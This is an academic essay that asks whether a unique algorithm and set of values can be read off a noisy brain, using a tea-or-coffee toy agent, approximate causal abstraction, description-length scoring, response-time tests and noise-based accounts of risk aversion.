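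A real coin-tossing state would be identifiable before the choice and would lead to tea half the time. This answers the objection that such a state can always be found by taking the 10% of offers on which Ana slips, adding another 10% on which she took tea, and calling these the occasions when she tossed a coin. The proportions are right, but one has to know the result of each choice to decide which occasions to include. Chalmers's requirement that each component of an algorithm should have its own region of the brain also rules out many invented states of this kind.

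Egan's account offers another way to exclude them. She argues that how finely we should describe a computing mechanism depends on which differences the systems that use it can detect. Even if a rock's atoms happen to go through the right transitions for addition, people can't add with it because they can't tell its states apart. By the same reasoning, molecular noise that no other circuit can detect would be a disturbance rather than a random step in the brain's algorithm, even if it changed the choice.

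The readings also imply different things about what would have happened if Ana had favoured coffee. If a fault always swaps the chosen drink for the other one, she would have taken tea on an occasion with a fault. If a coin toss decided the drink, her taste would have made no difference on that occasion. But both rules give a coffee lover a 10% chance of tea. *Coalescence in Markov chains* (2025) describes random processes of this kind as lotteries over fixed rules. As in the café example, an experimenter can't tell from the probabilities alone which lottery is at work, and could find out only if the noise had an identifiable source.

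Physical evidence is harder to find for the reading in which a single random step gives tea with probability 0.9. If the synapses became more reliable and the brain compensated until the rate of choosing tea returned to 0.9, that would suggest that the randomness was part of the method. The experiments on learning in volatile conditions found that people do adjust how randomly they choose, but a brain could also do this by changing how often it tossed a coin.

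These tests would settle a clear case, but real brains may not be clear cases. In the card game, most of the imprecision arose while people combined the evidence, and it grew with every card. If Ana's choices of drink are like that, the random variation is spread through the process that compares tea with coffee. The facts would then support "take tea with probability 0.9" as a summary, but it would not be quite right to say that she decides perfectly and then slips, or that a separate process tosses a coin.

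### Equal probabilities are rare

The probabilistic criterion allows noise but requires exactly equal probabilities. If p1 led to tea with probability 0.9000 and p2 with probability 0.9001, they could not share a formal state. In *Information-Theoretic Reduction of Markov Chains*, Bernhard Geiger (2022; not the Geiger who works on causal abstraction) calls exact lumpability "quite rare". For any given grouping that merges states, the lumpable chains form a null set, so a chain with randomly chosen probabilities has probability zero of being lumpable under that grouping.

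Probabilities in real systems aren't random, and symmetry can make the condition hold exactly. Atay and colleagues prove that a grouping is valid if the members of each group are interchangeable, meaning that swapping them leaves all the probabilities unchanged. For example, in a simulated population where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, it may be enough to count how many people hold each opinion. Neurons are not interchangeable in this way, because each has its own connections and mix of ion channels. Two patterns of activity that both amount to favouring tea will therefore almost certainly differ slightly in how often they lead to choosing tea.

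The coarsest exact grouping of a real brain's states would therefore probably merge almost none of them. The answer would still be unique, but it would be little more than a list of the brain's physical states and their probabilities, and would do very badly on Ku's compression criterion. One could treat 0.90 and 0.86 as close enough, but someone would have to choose the tolerance.

### Where are the beliefs and preferences?

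Even if the probabilities were exactly equal, nothing in the unique machines would count as a preference by itself. The group {p1, p2} has a 0.9 chance of leading to tea, and "favours tea" is our name for it. The ε-machine for Ana's choices has one state, which does not show why she takes tea. Someone can read that state as a strong liking for tea, as indifference combined with a habit, or as a liking for coffee combined with a belief that the labels are wrong.

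Richer observations would give a larger machine. If the record included what Ana and Ben say about their drinks, they would have different ε-machines, because only Ben would keep complaining that the labels are wrong. But the theorem would only give a set of states that differ in their predictions, without classifying those differences as beliefs or desires. Bisimulation has a similar limitation. If an analyst labels some states "believes the labels are wrong", that belief will appear in the coarsest grouping, but only because the analyst supplied the label.

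Ku does this reading explicitly, because she accepts only algorithms with separate parts for credences and preferences. The uniqueness theorems show that there is one smallest machine, but not that there is one smallest machine with those parts. For the choice between the two covered cups, Ana's algorithm and Ben's both have the required parts, and neither is smaller.

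## Can an approximate criterion restore a single algorithm?

The probabilistic criterion merges almost none of a brain's states because it requires exactly equal probabilities. An *approximate criterion* allows small differences. One version sets a tolerance and accepts any algorithm whose errors stay within it. Another picks the algorithm with the best combined score for accuracy and simplicity.

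### Implementation within a tolerance

Scientists routinely use models that are only roughly right. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) give the example of El Niño, a climate pattern in the Pacific. A detailed model has wind speeds and sea temperatures for every point on a grid. A simpler model has one variable each for wind and temperature, and its predictions are close to those of the detailed model.

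Their definition keeps the two routes of causal abstraction (change the brain and translate the result, or translate the change and run the algorithm) but measures the gap between the two results. The algorithm fits within a tolerance α if, for every change and every background condition,

distance(translated result from the brain, result from the algorithm) ≤ α

If α is 0, this is the exact criterion again.

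This version doesn't help with noise, because it measures the error under the worst background conditions, and those include the noise. If the wrong drink counts as an error of 1, the rule "always take tea" has a worst-case error of 1, whether the agent slips one time in ten or one time in a million. For systems with probabilities, Beckers and colleagues therefore average the error over the noise and take the worst case only over changes to the system. They also define a version that measures how often errors exceed a certain size, for cases where small errors are acceptable.

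Suppose the toy agent takes tea with probability 0.90 in p1 and 0.86 in p2. An algorithm that merges them into one state with a 0.88 chance of tea fits within a tolerance of 0.02. If we line up the algorithm's random draws with the brain's as closely as possible, the two choose different drinks on 2% of offers. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar idea for Markov chains, in which a chain is made exactly lumpable by changing each of its probabilities by at most a small amount, ε. Here, 0.90 and 0.86 both become 0.88.

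A tolerance also lets us call a slip a mistake, because a brain can now run a simple algorithm imperfectly.

### Nothing in the brain sets the tolerance

Suppose the toy agent's other two states, q1 and q2, lead to tea with probabilities 0.10 and 0.14. More algorithms fit as the tolerance grows.

| Tolerance | An algorithm that now fits |
|---|---|
| 0 | Four states, each with its own chance of tea |
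| 0.02 | Two states, with chances of tea of 0.88 and 0.12 |
| 0.14 | Two states, "always take tea" and "always take coffee" |
| 0.40 | One state, "toss a fair coin" |

An algorithm that fits at one tolerance also fits at every looser one. At 0.40, the agent runs all four algorithms, including one in which it has no preference. Most people would call 0.40 too loose, but nothing in the agent's brain makes 0.02 the right tolerance rather than 0.01, which would distinguish p1 from p2.

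We also choose how to measure distance. Beckers and colleagues call this choice "application-dependent" and leave it open. In their example, a model's variables include gender and height. A researcher who doesn't care about gender can give errors about it zero weight, while another can ignore height. In Ana's case, someone would have to decide whether an algorithm that predicts her drink correctly but her reaction time incorrectly is better than one that does the reverse.

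Even "within ε" has several meanings, and Spork and colleagues compare eight ways to define it. Their own version adds up the changes to all of a state's probabilities, so moving tea from 0.90 to 0.88 and coffee from 0.10 to 0.12 counts as 0.04. Under another, two states that behave completely differently can count as close for any ε above 0, because a chain of states connects them and each is close to the next. *Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (2025) requires two tolerances and suggests adding a third for differences in rewards.

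### Rival groupings

Suppose an agent is equally likely to choose tea or coffee. With a tolerance of 0.02, an algorithm that gives tea a probability of 0.52 fits, and so does one that gives it 0.48. The first leans towards tea and the second towards coffee, although they differ by only 0.04. Two algorithms that fit under the same mapping can't differ by more than twice the tolerance, because each must be within the tolerance of the brain. If they use different mappings, there is no such limit, because their states may not stand for the same things.

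A tolerance also undermines one of the uniqueness results for probabilistic systems. The coarsest exact grouping is unique because overlapping groups can always merge, but this is no longer true when states only have to be close rather than equal. Suppose an agent has three states, with chances of choosing tea of 0.90, 0.86 and 0.82. A tolerance of 0.02 allows the first two to merge at 0.88, or the last two to merge at 0.84, but merging all three would take a tolerance of 0.04. This leaves two equally coarse groupings, and the middle state counts as a strong liking for tea in one and a weaker liking in the other. Spork and colleagues give an example with the same structure.

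Recording which pairs of states are close, without sorting them into groups, avoids this. For one standard definition of closeness, there is always a single largest set of such pairs. But an algorithm needs definite states, which a list of pairs doesn't provide. The middle state would be close to both of its neighbours, which aren't close to each other.

Exact copies of a state can also affect whether two agents match within a tolerance. Suppose that each morning one agent enters a state with a 0.90 chance of tea or a state with a 0.82 chance, with equal probability. A second agent always enters a state with a 0.86 chance. If each chance can be adjusted by up to 0.02, the agents can't be made to match, because the second agent's only state can't match both of the first agent's. Suppose the second agent instead has two identical states, each with a 0.86 chance of tea, and enters each half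 the time. Its behaviour is the same, but one copy can now move to 0.88 and the other to 0.84, and the first agent's states can move to the same two values. Spork and colleagues prove that groupings based on a tolerance can depend on duplicate states in this way. A brain's redundant copies could therefore determine whether it falls within the tolerance, even if they never affect its behaviour.

### How a small error grows

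A tolerance for each step gives a weaker guarantee over longer stretches of behaviour. Bian and Abate (2017) derive a bound for this in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*. If an algorithm matches a brain to within ε at each step, then after k steps the probability of any set of possible sequences differs between them by at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ, which is never more than k × ε.

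They also explain how well an observer could use such a difference to tell the brain from the algorithm. Suppose someone secretly tosses a fair coin to choose between the two, and shows the observer only the resulting sequence of drinks. If the largest difference in probability is d, the best possible observer guesses correctly with probability ½ + ½d.

| Offers | Simple bound, with ε = 0.02 | Tighter bound | Best observer guesses correctly at most |
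|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 51% of the time |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 59% |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 82% |
| 200 | More than 1 | 0.98 | 99% |

Probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the simple bound rules out no differences after 50 offers. The tighter bound still rules out some after 50 offers, but very few after 200.

These are upper limits on the error, and the actual error may be much smaller. For the toy agent in p1 or p2, the difference between its real sequence of choices and the one from the merged state is only about 0.17 after 50 offers, so the best observer would correctly guess which of the two produced the choices about 59% of the time. The merged state's errors don't accumulate, because a wrong estimate for one offer doesn't affect the next.

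The worst case for an approximate criterion is an error that can't be undone. Suppose two agents favour tea. One always will, but after each offer the other has a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching to coffee for good. Their switching probabilities differ by only 0.001 per offer, but the second agent has a 63% chance of switching within 1,000 offers and is certain to switch eventually. Spork and colleagues describe a similar system in which three states differ by less than any tolerance above 0, yet their chances of ever reaching a certain goal are 0, ½ and 1.

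One solution is to require a match for only a limited number of steps. *Sound approximate and asymptotic probabilistic bisimulations for PCTL* (2021) does this by setting both the number of steps and the error allowed in each step. In its example, which compares an ideal padlock with a real one, the error that must be allowed for the two to match grows as the number of steps increases from one to three. Someone who wants to predict Ana's drinks this week could reasonably choose a week as the limit. A limit is much harder to choose for Ku's proposal, which simulates all the ways a person could continue from here.

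### Scoring instead of a threshold

Scoring the rules avoids the need for a cut-off. The best-known method is *minimum description length*, which adds the number of bits needed to write down a rule to the number needed to record its errors, and chooses the rule with the smallest total. Ku's demand for compression is similar in spirit.

Suppose a rule such as "Ana takes tea" predicts 90% of Ana's choices between tea and coffee. An efficient code based on this rule uses log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits, for each choice that fits the rule and log₂(1/0.1), or about 3.32 bits, for each exception. Encoding 1,000 choices with 100 exceptions therefore takes about 469 bits. A second rule predicts 95% of her choices but is 200 bits longer, perhaps because it includes how Ana has slept.

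| | Shorter rule (90% right) | Longer rule (95% right) |
|---|---|---|
| Extra length of the rule | 0 bits | 200 bits |
| Errors over 1,000 choices | 469 bits | 286 bits |
| Total for 1,000 choices | 469 bits | 486 bits |
| Errors over 2,000 choices | 938 bits | 573 bits |
| Total for 2,000 choices | 938 bits | 773 bits |

The shorter rule wins over 1,000 choices, and the longer rule wins over 2,000. The two are level at about 1,095 choices.

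A Bayesian can treat the same numbers as odds. If each extra bit of length halves a rule's prior probability, then after 1,000 choices the shorter rule is favoured by 17 bits, or more than 100,000 to one. After 1,200 choices the longer rule is favoured by 19 bits, or more than 500,000 to one. This reversal makes sense if the choices are evidence about which rule Ana follows, since more evidence can overturn a confident opinion. It makes less sense as an account of what determines which algorithm her brain runs, because her brain might be the same at both points.

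Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, applies the Bayesian approach to values directly. Preference utilitarianism is the view that we should satisfy the preferences of all beings as far as possible. To state it without assuming in advance which things have preferences, Oesterheld uses cellular automata, simple simulated worlds made of cells that change state according to fixed rules. He gives each possible utility function u a weight for each structure, meaning each arrangement of cells:

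P(u | structure) = P(structure | u) × P(u) / P(structure)

P(u) is higher for simpler utility functions. P(structure | u) is the probability that an approximately rational agent who wanted to maximize u would choose this structure. This term prevents a structure from being assigned a goal just because it brings about something that would happen anyway. For example, almost everything increases entropy, so the fact that a structure increases it doesn't show that the structure wants to.

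Oesterheld defines a structure's welfare as a weighted sum of all possible utility functions instead of choosing one. Suppose there are only two functions. One assigns 10 to tea and 4 to coffee, and the other assigns 4 to tea and 10 to coffee. If both are equally simple, and an agent who wanted tea would be three times as likely to choose Ana's brain as one who wanted coffee, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. Tea is then worth 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 4 = 8.5 to Ana, and coffee is worth 5.5.

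This avoids having to find a single algorithm, but the weights aren't degrees of belief in a hidden fact. Oesterheld says there is no actual utility function behind them, because only the structure exists. He also calls the prior probabilities "ultimately subjective", so someone with different priors would give Ana different values without being wrong about her brain.

### Which choices count?

In ordinary statistics, the number of choices in the calculation is the number that somebody observed. A complete causal model of Ana's brain doesn't fix this number, because we could use it to simulate as many choices as we liked. The more choices we include, the less a rule's length matters. A rule that is a million bits longer but saves a thousandth of a bit per choice would score better after a billion choices. With no limit on choices, simplicity would only break exact ties, and the best rule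 would be the most accurate description of the brain, with almost none of its states merged. Setting the number of choices therefore has the same effect as setting a tolerance, and nothing in the brain determines either one.

We also have to decide how much each kind of case counts. Beckers and colleagues point out that people often use a high-level model because they want to ignore rare cases. Someone who sets a room to 70°F isn't thinking of the case where one corner is superheated and the rest is frozen, even if the average is 70°F. Beckers and colleagues therefore allow a probability distribution over the ways of carrying out a change. For the room, we know something about these probabilities, because a heater with a fan will probably spread the heat fairly evenly.

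If we weighted a brain's cases by how often they occur in the person's life, an algorithm could make up for being wrong about a rare decision by predicting common ones slightly better. A person might choose a drink 30,000 times and decide only once whether to donate a kidney, but most people would say that the kidney decision is better evidence of what the person values.

Alternatively, we could count every physical state equally. Even 100 neurons that could each only be on or off would have about 10³⁰ possible patterns. A person who entered a new pattern every millisecond for 80 years would go through about 2.5 × 10¹² of them, so the score would depend almost entirely on patterns that the person never has, many of which might not occur in any working brain. It would also depend on how finely we divided the states.

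A third option is to give more weight to the cases that reveal the most about someone's values. But identifying those cases assumes we already know something about them.

In a comment on *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, Ku agrees that her method covers responses to all possible inputs, but she doesn't say how much each should count. In the first version of her proposal, the algorithm should compress the brain's behaviour, while in *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* it should compress the brain's whole causal transition function. Including internal processes helps to distinguish people who act alike for different reasons. But a choice between two drinks contains at most one bit of information, whereas a record of whether each of 1,000 neurons fired in each millisecond of a single second has a million entries. An algorithm might therefore compress the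 data more by predicting a regular rhythm of neural activity slightly better than by getting every choice of drink right.

### Simple in which language?

The length of a rule depends on the language we write it in. Suppose the longer rule for Ana's choices needs 200 extra bits because we have to define "slept badly" in terms of neural activity. In a language that already had a word for it, the rule might need only 10 extra bits. The criterion would then favor the longer rule after about 55 choices instead of 1,095. Neither language is wrong, and a language closer to physics isn't obviously better for describing what somebody wants.

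Ku uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. No algorithm can compute it in general. She accepts this and suggests replacing it with a finite approximation, but the approximation would still need a programming language.

A standard reply is that any general-purpose language can contain a translator for any other, so switching languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of the translator. If one rule predicts Ana's choices better than another, enough data will outweigh this fixed amount.

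The reply fails if two algorithms fit equally well, since no amount of data will favour either one. In the example of Oesterheld's method, the two utility functions were equally simple and Ana's brain favoured tea by three to one. If the coffee function were two bits shorter in another language, its prior would be four times as high. The weights would become 3/7 for the tea function and 4/7 for the coffee function, and Ana's preference would reverse, with coffee worth about 7.4 to her and tea about 6.6.

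Sutter and colleagues' results with untrained networks show that the score must also count the length of the mapping. The score then depends even more on the language, because a mapping from billions of neurons could be far longer than the algorithm itself.

### What do charity and ambition add?

When accuracy and simplicity don't settle the matter, Ku relies on charity and ambition. *Charity*, a principle from the philosophy of interpretation, means preferring an interpretation that makes a person's beliefs and choices reasonable. It covers Ku's criteria of coherence and instrumental rationality.

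Charity of this kind can't distinguish Ana from Ben, who thinks somebody has swapped the labels, because both are coherent and both make the best choice given their beliefs. A stronger kind of charity would also favour interpretations that make people's beliefs true. If the labels are correct, it would favour Ana's algorithm even for Ben's brain. Oesterheld's method might make the same mistake, because it favours utility functions that a structure is good at satisfying, and a brain that keeps picking the wrong cup is bad at getting coffee.

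A more ambitious criterion does better because it makes more facts relevant. An algorithm in which Ben distrusts the labels explains his complaints about them, while one in which he trusts them does not. But a criterion can be too ambitious. If it favors algorithms that explain as much of the brain as possible by beliefs and preferences, it might select one that treats Ana's hiccup as a choice.

Charity has a similar problem with noise. Suppose Ana takes coffee one time in ten. Under one algorithm, these choices are slips. Under another, she wants tea nine times out of ten and coffee on the tenth, so she never makes a mistake. Both predict the same choices, but the second is more charitable and, let's say, 20 bits longer. We could add a penalty to each algorithm's length for every mistake she makes under it, and prefer the lower total. Over 1,000 choices, she makes 100 mistakes under the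 first algorithm. If the penalty is 0.1 bits per mistake, they add only 10 bits and we prefer the first algorithm. If it is 0.5 bits, they add 50 bits and we prefer the second. Whether we conclude that Ana sometimes wants coffee therefore depends on a penalty that we chose.

The criteria still rule out absurd algorithms, and different reasonable weightings of the criteria may often favour the same algorithm. The slips might also have a physical source that we could identify, in which case we wouldn't need to rely on charity. But where the evidence doesn't settle the choice, the criteria select one algorithm only because someone has decided how to weigh them.

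### Does implementation come in degrees?

Perhaps we don't need a cut-off because brains can run algorithms to a greater or lesser degree. Bostrom (2006) argues for something like this in *Quantity of experience* by considering computers with unreliable parts. He assumes that a computer running the right program would have conscious experiences, and asks what happens if its components sometimes fail. For example, an AND gate might follow its rule only 95% of the time and otherwise give a random output.

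Such a computer will usually go wrong on any long calculation, but by luck it could go through exactly the right states. Bostrom distinguishes three ways this could happen.

- Each component has a reliable core that a chance device sometimes switches off, and on this run the device never does. The computer runs the program.
- The device switches off some cores, but their random outputs happen to be right. The computer doesn't run the program and only mimics it.
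- The components have no reliable core. An AND gate, for example, simply has a 0.99 probability of giving the right output for any inputs. On this run, every component happens to do so.

The third and hardest case is a series of computers whose components become gradually less reliable, from perfect ones to ones whose outputs have nothing to do with their inputs. The first computer runs the program and the last one doesn't. Bostrom finds it implausible that an infinitesimal change in reliability somewhere in between could account for this difference. He concludes that the amount of experience varies smoothly, so that a computer could have, for example, 0.85 of a mind. There would be less experience in the same sense that there is less pain if one person has a headache than if two people do, but the experience would be no fainter or less vivid.

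Someone could instead hold that in the intermediate cases it is indeterminate whether the computer runs the program. Bostrom replies that we could still use fractional numbers to describe these cases more precisely.

The argument gives good reason to doubt that any particular tolerance separates running an algorithm from not running it. It less clearly shows that implementation comes in degrees. Under the probabilistic criterion, each computer in the series fully implements its own program, in which an AND gate gives the right output with probability 0.99, or 0.98, and so on. The question of degree arises only when we ask how well these computers run the original, deterministic program.

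The same is true of the toy agent. We could say that it runs "always take tea" to a high degree, or that it fully runs "take tea with probability 0.9". Under the first description, the agent would like tea just as much as a reliable agent does, not 90% as much, but it would count as less than one tea-lover. This is by analogy with Bostrom's unreliable computers, which have the same experiences as reliable ones but a smaller quantity of them. The smaller count might matter if we were dividing drinks among many agents, but it doesn't affect which drink we should bring this one.

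Degrees also don't settle the choice between rival algorithms. Bostrom's series compares many computers with a single program, but to find Ana's values we have to compare many algorithms with a single brain. If her brain ran one algorithm to degree 0.90 and another, with the opposite tastes, to degree 0.89, we could follow the one with the higher degree. But then the choice would depend on a difference of 0.01, which a slightly different measure of fit might reverse. We could instead combine the two in proportion to their degrees, as Oesterheld does with utility functions, but this would give Ana almost no preference between tea and coffee, although neither algorithm describes her as indifferent.

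## Do the algorithms that remain agree about the person's values?

If several algorithms fit Ana's brain and all give her the same values, it doesn't matter which one we use. Whether they agree depends partly on how strong her preferences are.

Suppose Ana chooses between tea and coffee, picks tea 52% of the time, and the tolerance is 0.05. Any algorithm that picks tea with a probability from 0.47 to 0.57 then fits, so she could slightly favour tea, slightly favour coffee or be indifferent. If she picks tea 90% of the time, the range is 0.85 to 0.95, and every algorithm that fits favours tea.

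A smaller tolerance would settle the 52% case, but only by treating a very small difference as meaningful. An observer would need to watch Ana make about 4,900 choices to have an 80% chance of telling 52% from 50%. At three drinks a day, that would take four and a half years, and her tastes might change in that time.

The algorithms also differ on how much she prefers one drink over the other. We can measure this with the rule that turned the mice's scores into probabilities, which here becomes P(tea) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is how much more she values tea than coffee, in units of the noise in her choices.

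| How often Ana picks tea | Chances of tea that fit | Values of d that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.47 to 0.57 | −0.12 to 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.85 to 0.95 | 1.73 to 2.94 |

At 52%, the algorithms differ on which drink she prefers, but she loses at most 0.28 units if she gets the wrong one. At 90%, they agree on the drink but differ more on how strongly she prefers it. If she loses one unit for each minute of waiting, they differ on whether tea is worth a two-minute wait.

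A near-even choice can still matter to a person, because d only compares a preference with the noise around it. If Ana had to decide whether to donate a kidney, and changed her mind so often that she was 52% likely to say yes at any moment, the noise might be hundreds of times larger than it is for drinks. A difference of 0.28 units could then matter a great deal to her.

### What choices and response times reveal

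The rule above assumes that noise is symmetric, favouring tea as often and as strongly as coffee. Economists call this kind of model a *random utility model*. Each option has a fixed value plus a random amount that changes from one occasion to the next, and the person chooses the option with the higher total.

If the noise is not symmetric, Ana may more often pick the drink she values less. Suppose tea appeals to her more than coffee by 1 unit on 60% of offers, and coffee appeals to her more by 2 units on the other 40%. She usually picks tea, but coffee is ahead by 0.2 units on average (0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1). *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) points out that someone who assumes nothing about the shape of the noise can always construct a case like this. Without such an assumption, we can't infer anything about a person's preferences from how often they make each choice.

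They show that response times can help, because people usually decide faster when one option is much better than the other. Suppose a choice takes 1/d seconds when one drink is ahead by d units. The table compares the case above with one in which coffee is only ever ahead by 0.5 units.

| In 100 offers | Coffee is sometimes ahead by 2 | Coffee is sometimes ahead by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tea choices | 60, each taking 1 second | 60, each taking 1 second |
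| Coffee choices | 40, each taking half a second | 40, each taking 2 seconds |
| Ahead on average | Coffee, by 0.2 | Tea, by 0.4 |

The test is to count how often Ana has chosen each drink by a given deadline. If she has chosen tea at least as often as coffee by every possible deadline, she doesn't prefer coffee. This works as long as bigger leads mean faster choices, even if nobody knows exactly how speed depends on the lead. Then, for any size of lead, tea has had a lead at least that big at least as often as coffee has, so the average can't favour coffee.

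In the right-hand case, tea passes at every deadline. In the left-hand case, tea fails at half a second, when Ana has chosen 40 coffees and no teas. Coffee also fails, because tea has overtaken it by the one-second deadline, so the test reveals no preference. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that the test finds every preference if the choices come from a model with symmetric noise, or from a drift-diffusion model, in which the brain accumulates evidence until the evidence reaches a threshold.

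If the noise is symmetric, response times can reveal a preference between two drinks that were never offered together. Suppose Ana picks hot chocolate over tea 80% of the time and over coffee 75% of the time. Let m be hot chocolate's average lead over tea. The lead is below 0 on the 20% of offers where she picks tea, so by symmetry it is above 2m on another 20%, which is a quarter of the offers where she picks hot chocolate. Larger leads produce faster choices, so the slowest choice in the fastest quarter of her hot chocolate choices shows how long she takes when the lead is 2m. For coffee, the same reasoning uses the fastest third. If the time for tea is shorter than the time for coffee, hot chocolate has a larger average lead over tea than over coffee, so Ana prefers coffee to tea.

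If she takes 0.9 seconds to choose hot chocolate over tea and 0.7 seconds to choose it over coffee, hot chocolate's lead over tea is smaller than its lead over coffee, so she prefers tea to coffee. Someone who looked only at how often she picked hot chocolate, and assumed equal noise in both pairs, would have concluded the opposite.

All of this assumes that people choose faster when their preferences are stronger. The man who prefers tea but reaches for coffee out of habit probably does so quickly, so his habit could look like a strong preference for coffee on this test. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge that impulsive tendencies complicate the link between speed and error.

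The random part of the model may also represent either mistakes in judging the drinks or real changes in taste from one offer to the next. If it represents mistakes, we should bring Ana the drink that has the highest average value, but if her tastes change, we should bring whichever drink she wants today. The same choices and response times fit both interpretations.

### Is caution about gambles a taste or a mistake?

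Suppose Ana can choose between a 50% chance of $20 and a smaller sum for certain. The gamble pays $10 on average. She usually takes the sure sum if it is more than $8.41 and usually gambles if it is less.

One explanation is that each extra dollar is worth a little less to her than the last. If her utility for x dollars is x^0.8, she is indifferent between the gamble and a sure sum C when

C^0.8 = 0.5 × 20^0.8

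Solving this gives C = 20 × 0.5^(1/0.8), or about $8.41. On this account, she dislikes risk, and someone acting for her should take a sure $9 over the gamble.

Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, offer a different explanation, in which she wants only to get as much money as possible but judges the amounts imprecisely. She can read and repeat the numbers correctly, but when she weighs the gamble by feel instead of doing the arithmetic, she relies on a rough impression of how large each amount is. This resembles the card game, in which most errors arose after people had seen the cards.

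Their model has four steps.

1. Each amount produces an impression equal to its logarithm plus a random error with standard deviation ν. The logarithm means that $10 and $20 feel as far apart as $20 and $40.
2. Ana also has a sense of which amounts are typical. The logarithms of those amounts have a standard deviation of σ.
3. Because her impression is unreliable, her best estimate lies between the impression and a typical amount. On an occasion when the random error is zero, her estimate of an amount X is proportional to X^β, where β = σ² / (σ² + ν²).
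4. She gambles if half her estimate of the larger amount is greater than her estimate of the sure sum.

She therefore switches where C^β = 0.5 × 20^β, which is the same equation as before with β in place of the utility exponent. If the noise ν is half of σ, then β = 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8, and she switches at $8.41. Without noise, β would be 1 and she would switch at $10.

Doubling an amount multiplies her estimate of it by only 2^0.8, or 1.74, so a 50% chance of double the money seems to her worth 0.87 times the sure sum. On this account, someone acting for her should take the gamble instead of the sure $9, and over 100 such choices she would end up with about $1,000 instead of $900.

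The two explanations can also match away from the switching point. Suppose a second person's utility really is x^0.8, and she compares options, with random error, by the ratio of their utilities. If the error has the right size, she will accept every gamble of this kind exactly as often as the first person, whatever the amounts.

Khaw and colleagues also tested more conventional models of taste, which add random noise to each option's utility. In those models, choices become more consistent as the sums of money grow, because the differences in utility grow while the noise stays the same. In their own model, only the ratio of the two sums matters. They gave 20 students several hundred choices each between a sure sum of $5.55 to $31.40 and a 58% chance of a larger one. The ratio predicted the choices well, although the pattern was less clear at $31.40. Their model fitted the data far better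 than the conventional ones, but this doesn't rule out a taste with noise like the second person's.

Changing the conditions is a better way to separate the two explanations. A taste for safety should stay the same when someone is distracted, whereas β falls as noise increases. Khaw and colleagues cite an experiment by Gerhardt and others in which people became more cautious about gambles when they had to do more mental work while choosing. Khaw and colleagues also found that the people whose choices were most random tended to be the most cautious.

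The noise model also predicts that Ana will usually gamble if she must choose between losing $9 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $20, because she underestimates the larger loss. People often do gamble to avoid a sure loss. A utility function for wealth that makes someone cautious about gains would make them cautious about losses too. To explain both patterns as tastes, we would have to add a separate taste for gambling on losses.

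Khaw and colleagues accept that an extra dollar can be worth less to someone who has more money, and that this may justify some caution about large gambles. But they argue that it can't explain much caution about sums as small as $20.

### What brain recordings add

In one explanation, Ana's caution comes from her utility function, and her representation of the amounts can be accurate. In the other, her utility function is a straight line, and her caution comes from noise in her representation of the amounts. Someone who can measure how precisely a brain represents amounts may therefore be able to choose between them.

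de Hollander, Grueschow and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid changes in risk attitudes originate from Bayesian inference*, did this with 30 people in a brain scanner. On each trial, a participant chose between a sure payoff and a 55% chance of a larger one. The payoffs appeared one after the other as clouds of coins, so participants had to remember the first while looking at the second. If memory adds noise, people should pull their estimate of the first payoff further towards a typical amount. They should therefore overestimate the first payoff when it is small and underestimate it when it is large.

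The researchers turned each switching point into a score, which is 55% for someone who cares only about average winnings and higher for someone who gambles more readily. When the gamble came first, the average score was 58% with the smallest stakes and 37% with the largest. The 58% figure has a wide margin of error that includes 55%, but the effect of order and stakes together was very clear. A standard model with a fixed utility function can't explain this effect because it ignores which option came first. Another 58 people showed the same main effects when they saw numerals instead of coins.

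The researchers then estimated the first payoff from activity in the parietal cortex, an area towards the back of the brain that responds to quantities. They used the uncertainty of each estimate to measure how noisily the brain represented the amount. Participants with noisier activity also had noisier representations according to the model of their choices. The same was true from trial to trial within one person. When the activity was noisier, choices were less consistent and further from risk-neutral (18.5 percentage points away, compared with 16.7 when it was less noisy).

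That difference of 1.8 points is small. Even on the clearer trials, people were 16.7 points from neutral, and much of that gap could reflect real tastes. The payoffs estimated from the scans also correlated only weakly with the actual payoffs (about 0.17), so the true effect of noise is probably larger than the measured one. The researchers did not manipulate activity in the parietal cortex, so this evidence is correlational. The effect of presentation order is stronger evidence because they controlled the order.

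Calling this noise a mistake also assumes that the activity represents an amount of money and not how much the person wants it. Earlier work by the same group gives good evidence for this assumption. They measured the activity while people judged quantities, with no gamble involved, and its precision predicted how cautious those people were in separate choices about money.

The model also suggests that people who seem to love risk may instead have unusual beliefs. The risk-seeking participants tended to expect larger payoffs from gambles. A cautious person and a bold one might therefore want the same thing and differ only in what they expect.

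### When the person wants the noise

So far, noise has only interfered with what Ana wants, but she might also want to vary her choices. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Agranov and Ortoleva among the evidence that people often choose differently when they face the same options again. De Hollander and colleagues mention that one proposed explanation for inconsistent choices is a preference for responding randomly.

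Suppose Ana picks tea 52% of the time because she likes to leave the decision to chance. It would be a mistake to bring her tea every day just because she picks it more often, or to conclude that she doesn't mind what she gets. She does mind whether the drink varies.

A utility function over drinks can't represent a preference for the coin toss over either drink. If tea and coffee are each worth 10, a coin toss between them is also worth 10. If one is worth more, the toss is worth less than the better drink. To represent the preference, we would have to either include how the drink was chosen in the description of the outcome or use a ranking of lotteries that doesn't follow expected utility. Ku's change from ranking outcomes to ranking lotteries allows the second option, but a criterion that rewards agreement with expected utility would count against it.

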